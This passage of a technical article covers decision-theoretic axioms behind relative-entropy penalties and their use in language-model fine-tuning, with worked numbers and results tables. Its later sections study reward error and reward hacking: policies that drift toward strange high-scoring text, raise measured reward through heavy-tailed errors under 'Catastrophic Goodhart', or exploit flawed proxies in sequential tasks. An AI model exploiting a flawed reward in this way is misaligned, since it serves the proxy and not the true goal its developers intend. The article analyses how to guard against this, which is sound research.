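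The proof uses a coin that pays ε or −ε with equal probability, plus a fixed amount that makes the coin's value exactly zero. (For a free-energy agent with β = 1 and ε = 0.1, this amount is about −0.005.) Some exponential mean also gives this adjusted coin a value of zero. Suppose the agent tosses the coin repeatedly and adds up the payoffs. Time consistency and translation invariance imply that each further toss adds nothing to the value, so under any bounded stopping rule the value of the final total equals the starting amount. This also holds for the exponential mean. A suitable stopping rule can approximate any bounded distribution of utility, so the agent's value and the exponential mean approximately agree on every problem, and the error disappears as ε shrinks.

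In a companion theorem, strict monotonicity and continuity conditions replace translation invariance, and the resulting class is exactly the generalized means. Time consistency therefore gives the form we assumed at the start, and translation invariance then makes g linear or exponential.

Lacker uses duality to give a new proof that relative entropy is the only divergence, up to a factor, that obeys the chain rule. He also shows, under a technical condition, that staging a decision never lowers its value if and only if splitting the decision never raises its cost. Gottwald and Braun later attributed this property to every f-divergence, but Lacker had found that few divergences other than relative entropy and its slight modifications have it.

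The theorem also requires a to be the same at every stage. Ortega and Lee describe decision trees as nested certainty equivalents, in which the agent's choices, chance events and an opponent's moves can each have a different value of a, which may be positive, zero or negative. We can merge two neighboring stages only if they have the same a.

### Adding up independent gambles

Additivity is a weaker condition than time consistency. If the default chooses a dish and a route home independently, and their utilities add, the value of the two decisions together should be the sum of their separate values. Kupper and Schachermayer point out that time consistency implies this kind of additivity, because the agent can value the route first and then add that fixed amount to the utility of every dish.

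Additivity alone leaves more possibilities. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, consider rules that assign a number to every bounded random quantity, depend only on its distribution, and give a sure amount its own value. A rule is monotone if the number never falls when every threshold becomes at least as likely to be exceeded. Every rule that is also additive over independent quantities has the form

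V(U) = ∫ K_a(U) dμ(a), where K_a(U) = (1/a) log E_q[ exp(aU) ].

Here μ is a unique set of weights that add up to one and can fall on any a from minus infinity to plus infinity. K_0 is the expectation, and the two extremes are the minimum and maximum. An additive value is thus an average of free-energy values with different coefficients β = 1/a, and may include cautious ones with negative a. Using a single β requires a further assumption.

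For example, suppose an agent is fully alert on half its days and never deliberates on the others. Before it knows which kind of day it will have, its value for a menu is halfway between the maximum utility and the average utility under the default. For the four options above, this is (1.0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. Valuing them in stages by the same rule gives 0.3 and 0.8 for the pairs and 0.675 overall, because the staged calculation allows alertness to change between choosing a category and choosing an option. An agent whose alertness lasts all day is not irrational, so time consistency rules out not only mistakes but also any variation in β that the value averages over.

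If utility is normally distributed under the default, every additive value for which K_a stays finite reduces to the mean plus c/2 times the variance, where c is the average of a. We therefore can't tell from such problems whether an agent uses one value of a or several.

The formula for halved chi-squared, E_q[U] + Var_q[U]/(2β), is additive over independent decisions because variances of independent quantities add. It isn't a counterexample, though, because, as we saw, it isn't monotone and fails once an option drops out. In the running example at β = 1, one decision is worth 1.005, so additivity would make two independent copies worth 2.010. Their true value is 1.983, because the agent never picks the combination of both worst options.

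Mu and colleagues give a practical argument for additivity. Suppose a firm's employees choose independently between gambles. Unless they all rank gambles by the same monotone additive rule, their combined choices can leave the firm with a stochastically dominated result, one that is less likely to reach any given payoff than another result they could have chosen.

The condition has to be limited to independent quantities. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) includes a proof that a monotone rule that is additive for all gambles, independent or not, must be the expectation. In the running example at β = 1, the agent values the utilities (0, 1, 2) at 1.027 and (2, 1, 0) at 1.550. In two separate choices, it can favor the third option in the first and the first option in the second. It can't do both if a single choice brings both sets of utilities. Every option then has a total utility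 of 2, so the choice is worth 2 rather than 2.577, the sum of the separate values.

The result also depends on the restriction to bounded quantities. Three of the same researchers showed in 2020 that if utility can have any distribution with finite moments, the expectation is again the only monotone additive rule. For every other a, K_a is infinite for some of these distributions because their tails are too heavy.

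### The sure-thing principle

Economists often prefer to start from which of two things a person picks, without assuming any numerical value. Their best-known derivation of a relative-entropy term concerns someone who is cautious, not someone who is deliberating. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed in 2001 that a person who has a best guess q about the state of the world, but doesn't fully trust it, ranks an act f by

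min over p of { E_p[ u(f) ] + θ D(p‖q) }, with θ > 0.

An act f gives a lottery with known odds in each state, and u(f) is that lottery's expected utility. The minimum equals −θ log E_q[ exp(−u(f)/θ) ], which is K_a with a = −1/θ. Economists use the term "multiplier preferences" for preferences that rank acts by this value.

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, derives them from axioms. He starts from the broader class of variational preferences, which replace θ D(p‖q) with almost any convex cost c(p). Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini had characterized this class in 2006 by the following conditions:

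1. **Weak order.** The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. **Weak certainty independence.** Suppose the person mixes f and g, in the same proportion, with a lottery that doesn't depend on the state. Replacing that lottery with another one doesn't change which mixture the person prefers.
3. **Continuity.** Small changes in a mixture don't cause preferences to jump.
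4. **Monotonicity.** An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
5. **Uncertainty aversion.** If f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
6. **Nondegeneracy.** The person isn't indifferent between all acts.

(A further continuity condition matters only when there are infinitely many states.) Strzalecki adds Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle to these axioms, which says that if two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, the choice between them doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are. With at least three disjoint events that matter to the person, only multiplier preferences satisfy all the axioms. The sure-thing principle distinguishes them from other variational preferences.

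In this example, rain, cloud and sun are equally likely, and utility equals the payment. A risky bet pays 0 in rain and 1 in cloud, while a steady bet pays 0.37 in both. The two bets pay the same amount in sun. If that amount is 0, a cautious person with a halved chi-squared cost and θ = 1 prefers the steady bet, valuing it at 0.231 and the risky bet at 0.222. If it is 1, the same person prefers the risky bet, valuing it at 0.556 and the steady bet at 0.536. With relative entropy and the same θ, the person prefers the risky bet in both cases, because it is as good as a bet paying 0.380 in both rain and cloud, whatever the payment in sun.

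In Strzalecki's proof, the sure-thing principle and the other axioms imply that the person ranks acts by E_q[φ(u(f))] for some increasing φ, which is equivalent to ranking them by a generalized mean of utility. Weak certainty independence implies translation invariance, so φ(x + k) must be a positive multiple of φ(x) plus a constant. This makes φ linear or exponential, and uncertainty aversion excludes the exponentials that curve upward. The relative-entropy term appears only at the end, through duality. The person gives up the full independence axiom of expected utility theory, which would allow mixing with any act, not just with a fixed lottery.

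Without the known lotteries in this framework, a person with multiplier preferences would be indistinguishable from someone who maximizes expected utility with a more sharply curved utility function. Strzalecki uses Daniel Ellsberg's urns to show the difference. People typically prefer betting on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to betting on one from an urn with unknown proportions, even if they consider red and black equally likely in both. If winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, the first bet is worth 0.5, while at θ = 1 the second is worth 0.380.

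*Measuring ambiguity attitude* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2017) drops uncertainty aversion from Strzalecki's list of axioms. The remaining axioms also allow a person who maximizes over p and subtracts the relative-entropy term, which is the free-energy agent's objective. The paper estimates the term's coefficient for over 5,000 people in the Netherlands and the United States by finding the known chance of winning that each person found as attractive as a bet on an unknown urn. The median matching chance was 40.6% in the Dutch sample and 47.0% in the American one, so most people were cautious, but 22.6% and 35.9% respectively were on the free-energy side.

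These people could not change the color of the ball by thinking, so their answers show how they felt about uncertainty. Although the formula matches the free energy, β and the estimated coefficient need not measure the same thing.

### When randomizing has a value of its own

Other axioms put an entropy term directly into a person's utility for gambles. *Utility of gambling I* (Luce, Ng, Marley and Aczél, 2008) starts from axioms about gambles and *joint receipt*, which means getting two things at once. One assumption linking the two, segregation, is that a sure prize y together with a chance of x is equivalent to a gamble between "x and y" and y alone. The utility of a gamble then has one part that depends on its prizes and another that depends only on the events and the weights a person gives them. *Utility of gambling II* (2008) applies the theory to gambles with known probabilities, where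 the second part becomes an entropy.

The familiar axiom that Luce and his colleagues give up is idempotence, by which a gamble that pays x whatever happens is equivalent to x. Rommeswinkel (2019), in *Procedural Mixture Spaces*, abandons the same principle, which he calls reducibility, and keeps the rest of the standard theory: complete and transitive preferences, continuity, independence, and the freedom to regroup compound lotteries. If a gamble gives a with probability μ and b otherwise, its utility must be

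μ^r U(a) + (1 − μ)^r U(b) + w H(μ), with r > 0.

For r = 1, H is the Shannon entropy of the two probabilities, and the formula is expected utility plus a weight times entropy. For other r, H is 1 − μ^r − (1 − μ)^r. Regrouping determines both the weights and H. A prize reached through two lotteries must get the same weight as one reached directly with the product of their probabilities, so the weights are powers of the probabilities. The entropy terms must then agree between groupings, which leaves only these two forms of H.

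Rommeswinkel calls the second form Rényi entropy, but it contains no logarithm and is a multiple of Tsallis entropy. It also isn't an independent term. If we measure utility from w instead of from zero, by setting W = U − w, the formula becomes

W(gamble) = μ^r W(a) + (1 − μ)^r W(b),

and the entropy is gone. Only the Shannon form attaches a value to randomizing that we can't remove by moving the zero of utility.

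With w = β, the Shannon form is Ortega and Braun's free utility, which resembles the free energy but has no default policy. With w = 1, tossing a fair coin that gives the same dish either way adds 0.693 to the dish's utility, and ten tosses add 6.93. As with the repainted buses, relative entropy avoids this if the default probability is suitably split between the identical outcomes, so the free-energy value satisfies the axiom that Luce and Rommeswinkel drop.

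Rommeswinkel applies the Shannon form to a puzzle from Maurice Allais. Many people prefer 100 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million, and these two preferences together contradict expected utility. Let the utilities of nothing, 100 million and 500 million be 0, 1 and 1.2. The first gamble's expected utility is 1.01, above the sure prize's 1, but its entropy is 0.380 nats and the sure prize has none. The other two gambles have nearly equal entropies, 0.325 and 0.347. If entropy has weight w = −0.1, the sure prize has a higher value than the first gamble (1 against 0.972), and the 10% chance of 500 million has a higher value than the 11% chance of 100 million (0.087 against 0.075).

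The explanation works only if w is negative, meaning that the person dislikes randomness. If they could set the odds, they would always put all the probability on one option. The free energy, by contrast, produces random choice only if the weight is positive.

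## Changing the divergence in reinforcement learning and language-model training

Developers choose a deviation cost when they fine-tune a language model to make responses with a high reward U(x) more likely. The default policy q is the original model. The reward may come from an automatic check of the answer, or from a second model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. A model trained on reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract β D(p‖q). (Papers in this field call D(p‖q) "reverse KL" and D(q‖p) "forward KL".)

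A developer might prefer one divergence to another because of the axioms it satisfies, because it is easy to estimate from samples, or because it limits the damage when the reward is wrong. Training experiments can provide evidence about the second and third reasons. They can't show whether the chain rule is a good principle, although it does make estimation easier.

### Estimating the cost from samples

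A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The log ratio log(p/q) for the whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, and the average of this sum over responses drawn from p is the relative entropy. A training program can therefore estimate the relative entropy using only the probabilities of the tokens it has sampled, under p and q.

Chi-squared divergence depends on the average of the ratio itself, which is a product over tokens. If the agent in the running example makes its decision ten times, relative entropy rises tenfold, but chi-squared rises from 0.748 to about 265. Plans in which the agent picks the third option at least eight times make up 8% of the draws from p but contribute about two-thirds of the average ratio, so a small sample gives a poor estimate.

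Relative entropy can be estimated in more than one way from a response drawn from p. The simplest estimate, k1, is log(p/q). Another, k3, is q/p − 1 + log(p/q), which has the same average under p but is never negative. For the three options in the example, k1 is −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, while k3 is 0.766, 0.000 and 0.351. Both average 0.323.

The choice of estimate for relative entropy can affect training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adjusts the credit for each token by the deviations that follow it. With k3 this adjustment always lowers the token's credit, whereas with k1 it can raise or lower it. In mathematics tests with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, k1 did better, especially with reversed relative entropy. Samples from an older version of the policy also need reweighting. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues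 (2026) examine what weights each version of the penalty needs for training to follow the exact gradient.

### Two early alternatives

Lee, Choi and Oh (2018) replaced Shannon entropy with a Tsallis entropy of order 2 in reinforcement learning, which gives poor actions zero probability. They proved that the reward lost to the entropy term stays below a fixed bound for any number of actions, while the bound for Shannon entropy grows with the logarithm of that number. With 1,000 actions and equal weights on the two entropies, the bounds differ by a factor of about 14. Their agents also learned faster and obtained more reward than agents trained by existing methods. The reward in these tests was the real goal, so the results show how much reward is lost to the entropy term but not whether the term protects against a wrong reward. A 2019 sequel let the order vary, and the best order differed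 between tasks.

For language models, the main early alternative grew out of direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO assumes that people prefer response a to response b with a probability that depends only on U(a) − U(b). Under relative entropy, the optimal policy satisfies U(x) = β log( p(x)/q(x) ) + λ, so

U(a) − U(b) = β log( p(a)/q(a) ) − β log( p(b)/q(b) ).

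The unknown λ has gone. A developer can fit p directly to a set of human comparisons, without training a separate reward model.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the logarithm in DPO with the derivative f′ of a general f-divergence. Since f′(p/q) is as easy to compute as log(p/q), ease of estimation doesn't favor relative entropy in DPO. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the replacement works if f′ is undefined at zero, which rules out chi-squared. Wu and colleagues credit the 2023 paper with showing that other divergences can make a model's output more varied, but note that it gave no performance guarantees.

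### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues give a guarantee for χPO, a method whose cost is relative entropy plus half the chi-squared divergence, so f′(t) = t + log t up to a constant. χPO changes one line of DPO and adds a step that clips extreme values.

The argument for chi-squared concerns reward error. Let ε² be the mean squared error of the estimated reward under the default. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound used earlier for hidden harms, the average error under p is at most ε √(1 + χ²). If the agent also pays (β/2) χ², the error minus this penalty is never more than

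ε²/(2β) + β/2,

whichever policy it picks. Relative entropy gives no such bound, because it allows very large ratios p/q for rare responses.

χPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1 + χ² to come within a given distance of a target policy's reward, where χ² is the target's divergence from the default. This factor is 2 if the target always gives a response that the default gives with probability 1/2, and 2,000 if that probability is 1/2,000. The number of comparisons DPO needs depends instead on the policy that the default covers worst, among all those the model could represent. χPO achieves its best guarantee only if β is chosen to suit the target.

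A four-response example from the paper shows the difference. Take n = 1,000 comparisons. Response A has default probability 0.5 and reward 0.5. Responses B and C each have default probability 0.0005, and D has the rest. B is really worth 1, and C and D are worth 0. In about 14% of datasets neither B nor C appears, so the data can't show which of them is good. Suppose the fitted reward mixes them up. Here is how each method then compares with always giving response A:

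| Cost | β | Probability of C | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.05 | 0.957 | 0.478 |
| Relative entropy | 0.145 (its best) | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Relative entropy plus half chi-squared | 0.05 (its best) | 0.005 | 0.003 |

With relative entropy, lowering β makes the agent rely more on the mistaken reward for C, while raising it leaves too much probability on D. The paper also gives a more complex example in which DPO fails at every β.

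Huang and colleagues then trained Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter model, to summarize posts from the TL;DR dataset. Both methods used the same starting model, data and learning rate. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o chose over a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
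| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

This is evidence about protection against reward error, but mainly about robustness to bad settings, since the methods' best results differ by less than the standard errors. The same β also doesn't mean the same penalty strength, because χPO adds a second penalty to the first and so penalizes small deviations about twice as much. But that factor of two can't explain why DPO collapses at β = 0.005, because χPO still does well at that value, after a tenfold cut in β.

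The guarantee assumes that people's preferences reflect an underlying reward. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular, data that cover the best policy well are not enough for any algorithm to learn reliably.

### Penalizing unusual states

In a task with many steps, small changes in actions can lead an agent to states that its default policy rarely visits. If a controller gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than the default policy would at each step, every action stays close to the default, but the patient's glucose level can move far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare how often the learned and default policies visit each state and take each action there.

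They assume that the measured reward has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward under the default. Standardize both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the default, and call the measured one Y and the true one X. Then

Y = rX + √(1 − r²) W,

where W also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with X. Under a new policy p, the average of W is at most √χ², again by Cauchy–Schwarz. Rearranging gives

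E_p[X] ≥ ( E_p[Y] − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ) / r.

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has really improved. In a one-off decision, the agent can always make it positive by letting p/q rise linearly with the measured reward. In a sequential task, the agent may be unable to achieve the visit frequencies this requires. Laidlaw and colleagues show that improvement is hard to guarantee in general.

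They tested the penalties in five tasks. Within each task, all the methods used the same default policy and the same flawed reward. For each penalty, they report the median true reward over five runs at the penalty's best weight.

| Task | Default | No penalty | Actions, relative entropy | Actions, chi-squared | Visits, relative entropy | Visits, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
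| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Applying the penalty to visits to state–action pairs instead of to actions helped in all four sequential tasks. Changing the divergence made a large difference only in the gridworld. For the language model, the gap of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs with relative entropy. When the penalty applied to visits to states alone, relative entropy had the better median in the traffic and pandemic tasks. These results support penalizing visits to protect against reward error more strongly than they support using chi-squared. A developer would also have to choose the penalty's weight without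 seeing the true reward.

A divergence over visits is harder to estimate than one over actions, because no formula gives the ratio of the two policies' visit frequencies. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and use its output as an estimate of the log ratio. They retrain this network as the policy changes.

### Guarantees for learning online

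A developer can also collect new human comparisons during training. For this setting Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than log T, for every f-divergence whose f′ is undefined at zero. They measure the shortfall from the best attainable value of reward minus the penalty. The bound includes a constant that depends on f, which we can write as the largest value of

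1 / ( t f″(t) ), where t = p/q.

It equals 1 for relative entropy and is at least 1 for reversed relative entropy. It is below 1 for relative entropy plus chi-squared, and for relative entropy plus its reverse. In a simulation with ten actions and 25 reward features, these two mixed costs also gave smaller shortfalls than relative entropy.

Much of this advantage comes from scale, since both costs add a second penalty to relative entropy at the same weight. If we divide each f by f″(1), as before, relative entropy keeps its constant of 1. The constant for relative entropy plus chi-squared becomes the largest value of 3/(1 + 2t), which exceeds 1 whenever some response falls below its default probability. The constant for the other mixed cost is also above 1. Each method's shortfall is also measured against its own objective, so a smaller shortfall doesn't necessarily mean better responses.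 The theory shows that relative entropy isn't unique in its rate of learning, but it gives no strong reason to switch to another cost.

Latham and Moharrami study a fixed set of comparisons from two groups of people, with the requirement that the policy give the second group a minimum average reward. With relative entropy, the best policy is an exponential tilt by U₁ + κU₂, so only the number κ has to be found. They extend the analysis to other f-divergences under additional conditions.

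### Heavy-tailed errors

We saw that a limit on relative entropy may not bound expected harm if the harm has a heavy tail, and the same is true of expected reward. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−ax) for every a > 0. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the default and has a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a relative entropy below ε.

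The proof raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t and leaves proportions otherwise unchanged. This adds at least about c to the average, because each of those rewards exceeds t. If G(t) is the default probability of exceeding t, the relative entropy is at most about

(c/t) log( 1/G(t) ).

For a heavy tail and any a > 0, log(1/G(t)) is smaller than a·t when t is large enough. The relative entropy is then below a·c, which we can make as small as we like by choosing a small enough a.

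Take a reward that is always at least 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so its default average is 1.5. With c = 10, the policies are:

| t | New probability of exceeding t | Gain in average reward | Relative entropy | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 15 | 0.0000004 | 100 billion |

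The gain stays the same as the relative entropy goes to zero. The chi-squared divergence grows, so limiting it does bound the gain in this example. If the reward exceeded t with probability 1/t^1.5, its variance would be infinite and limiting chi-squared would no longer bound the gain, but the quantilizer's cap on p/q still would.

Now suppose that measured reward is true utility plus an error, and only the error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that a light-tailed quantity can't increase much on average when relative entropy is small, so the true utility of these policies ends up no higher than the default's. The policy's measured reward keeps rising while almost all of its behavior stays the same. The same holds for a language model that writes token by token. The new policy reweights responses only according to their reward, so by the chain rule its relative entropy over whole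 responses is no larger than its relative entropy over rewards.

The theorem proves that such policies exist but does not prove that training finds them. With a penalty on relative entropy instead of a limit, a heavy-tailed reward makes β log Z infinite for every β, so no policy is optimal and the outcome depends on the training procedure. Kwa and colleagues think relative entropy and reward would more likely both keep growing, in which case true utility could grow too.

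Light tails are not enough for safety, either. If utility and error are independent and light-tailed, utility has no upper limit and measured reward has a continuous distribution, true utility grows without limit as β falls. Dependence can prevent this. In one of their examples, utility is a standard normal variable, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Selecting only responses with a very high measured reward then favors middling responses with lucky errors. (They give the limit of average utility as 0. It is 1, because among the middling responses those with utility near 1 need the least luck.)

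To see whether real rewards are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 random token sequences, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the chat model's texts looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. A search for sequences with extreme rewards found little to gain from them. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a relative entropy of 13.35 nats.

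So neither model clearly met the theorem's main condition. The tests don't rule out a heavier tail elsewhere, because they measured total reward rather than its error and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. A reward with an upper limit, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, can't meet the condition. But imposing a limit can create a new error, as when a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

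### Keeping a variety of answers

Training on right-or-wrong rewards often improves a model's first answer but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this drop to relative entropy. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on one task (Bird), then tested it on Bird, another database task (Spider) and mathematics. In the last three columns, the model gets 16 attempts at each database problem and 8 to 64 at each mathematics problem.

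| Penalty | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| None | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| Relative entropy | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Intermediate, α = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.90 |
| Intermediate, α = 0.8 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.82 |
| Reversed relative entropy | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
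| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

The intermediate divergences get closer to reversed relative entropy as α rises. The model kept far more of its original ability on unfamiliar tasks under reversed relative entropy and Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The new methods change more than the divergence. They apply a penalty only to problems that the original model usually solves, and they rehearse its correct answers to those problems. In mathematics, the version with α = 0.2, the closest of the new methods to relative entropy, scores 9.45 points more than relative entropy, and moving from there to reversed relative entropy adds only 3.08 points. Most of the gain in mathematics may therefore come from the rehearsal. The divergence seems to matter more on Spider, where the score rises only as α does.

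Reversed relative entropy is also convenient to estimate. It is an average over responses from the default policy, which never changes, so Li and colleagues sample those responses once before training and don't need to keep the original model running.

The optimal policies can't explain a difference in variety among correct answers. Under any strictly convex f-divergence, responses with equal rewards have the same ratio p/q, so all correct answers keep their default proportions. If the default gives one correct method a probability of 0.1 and another 0.001, the optimal policy still makes the first 100 times as likely as the second. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with equal rewards and a weak penalty, both directions of relative entropy tend to specify a concentrated policy. They propose changing the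 target policy itself so that it covers many good answers.

Models also fail to reach the optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model can easily learn to repeat one correct answer, but learning to spread probability over all of them in the right proportions is much harder. Suppose the default is right half the time, with 100 equally likely correct answers. A model that always repeats one of them has reward 1 and relative entropy 5.30. A model that still gives all 100 equally often, but is wrong 1% of the time, has reward 0.99 and relative entropy 0.64. At any β below 0.0021, the model that repeats one answer has the higher free energy.

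*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward, which relative entropy only counteracts. It divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that common outcomes no longer displace rare ones and relative entropy is needed only to keep the policy near its default. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead changes how the model approaches its target t. Maximizing free energy amounts to minimizing D(p‖t), which penalizes the model little for missing some of the good answers. Minimizing D(t‖p) would penalize this more, but it requires samples from t, which are too hard to get, so the paper's method approximates that minimization.

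These experiments involve reward error in a broad sense, because the reward scores each answer correctly but doesn't measure variety. Their results differ on which direction of the divergence works best. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, relative entropy did better than its reverse on mathematics, probably because the reverse kept more randomness than was useful for the task. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found a clear advantage for the reverse, but measured the divergence from a rough reference built from the current policy, not from the original model. Matching such a reference closely has little value, so a penalty that mainly stops the model from dropping plausible tokens is more suitable.
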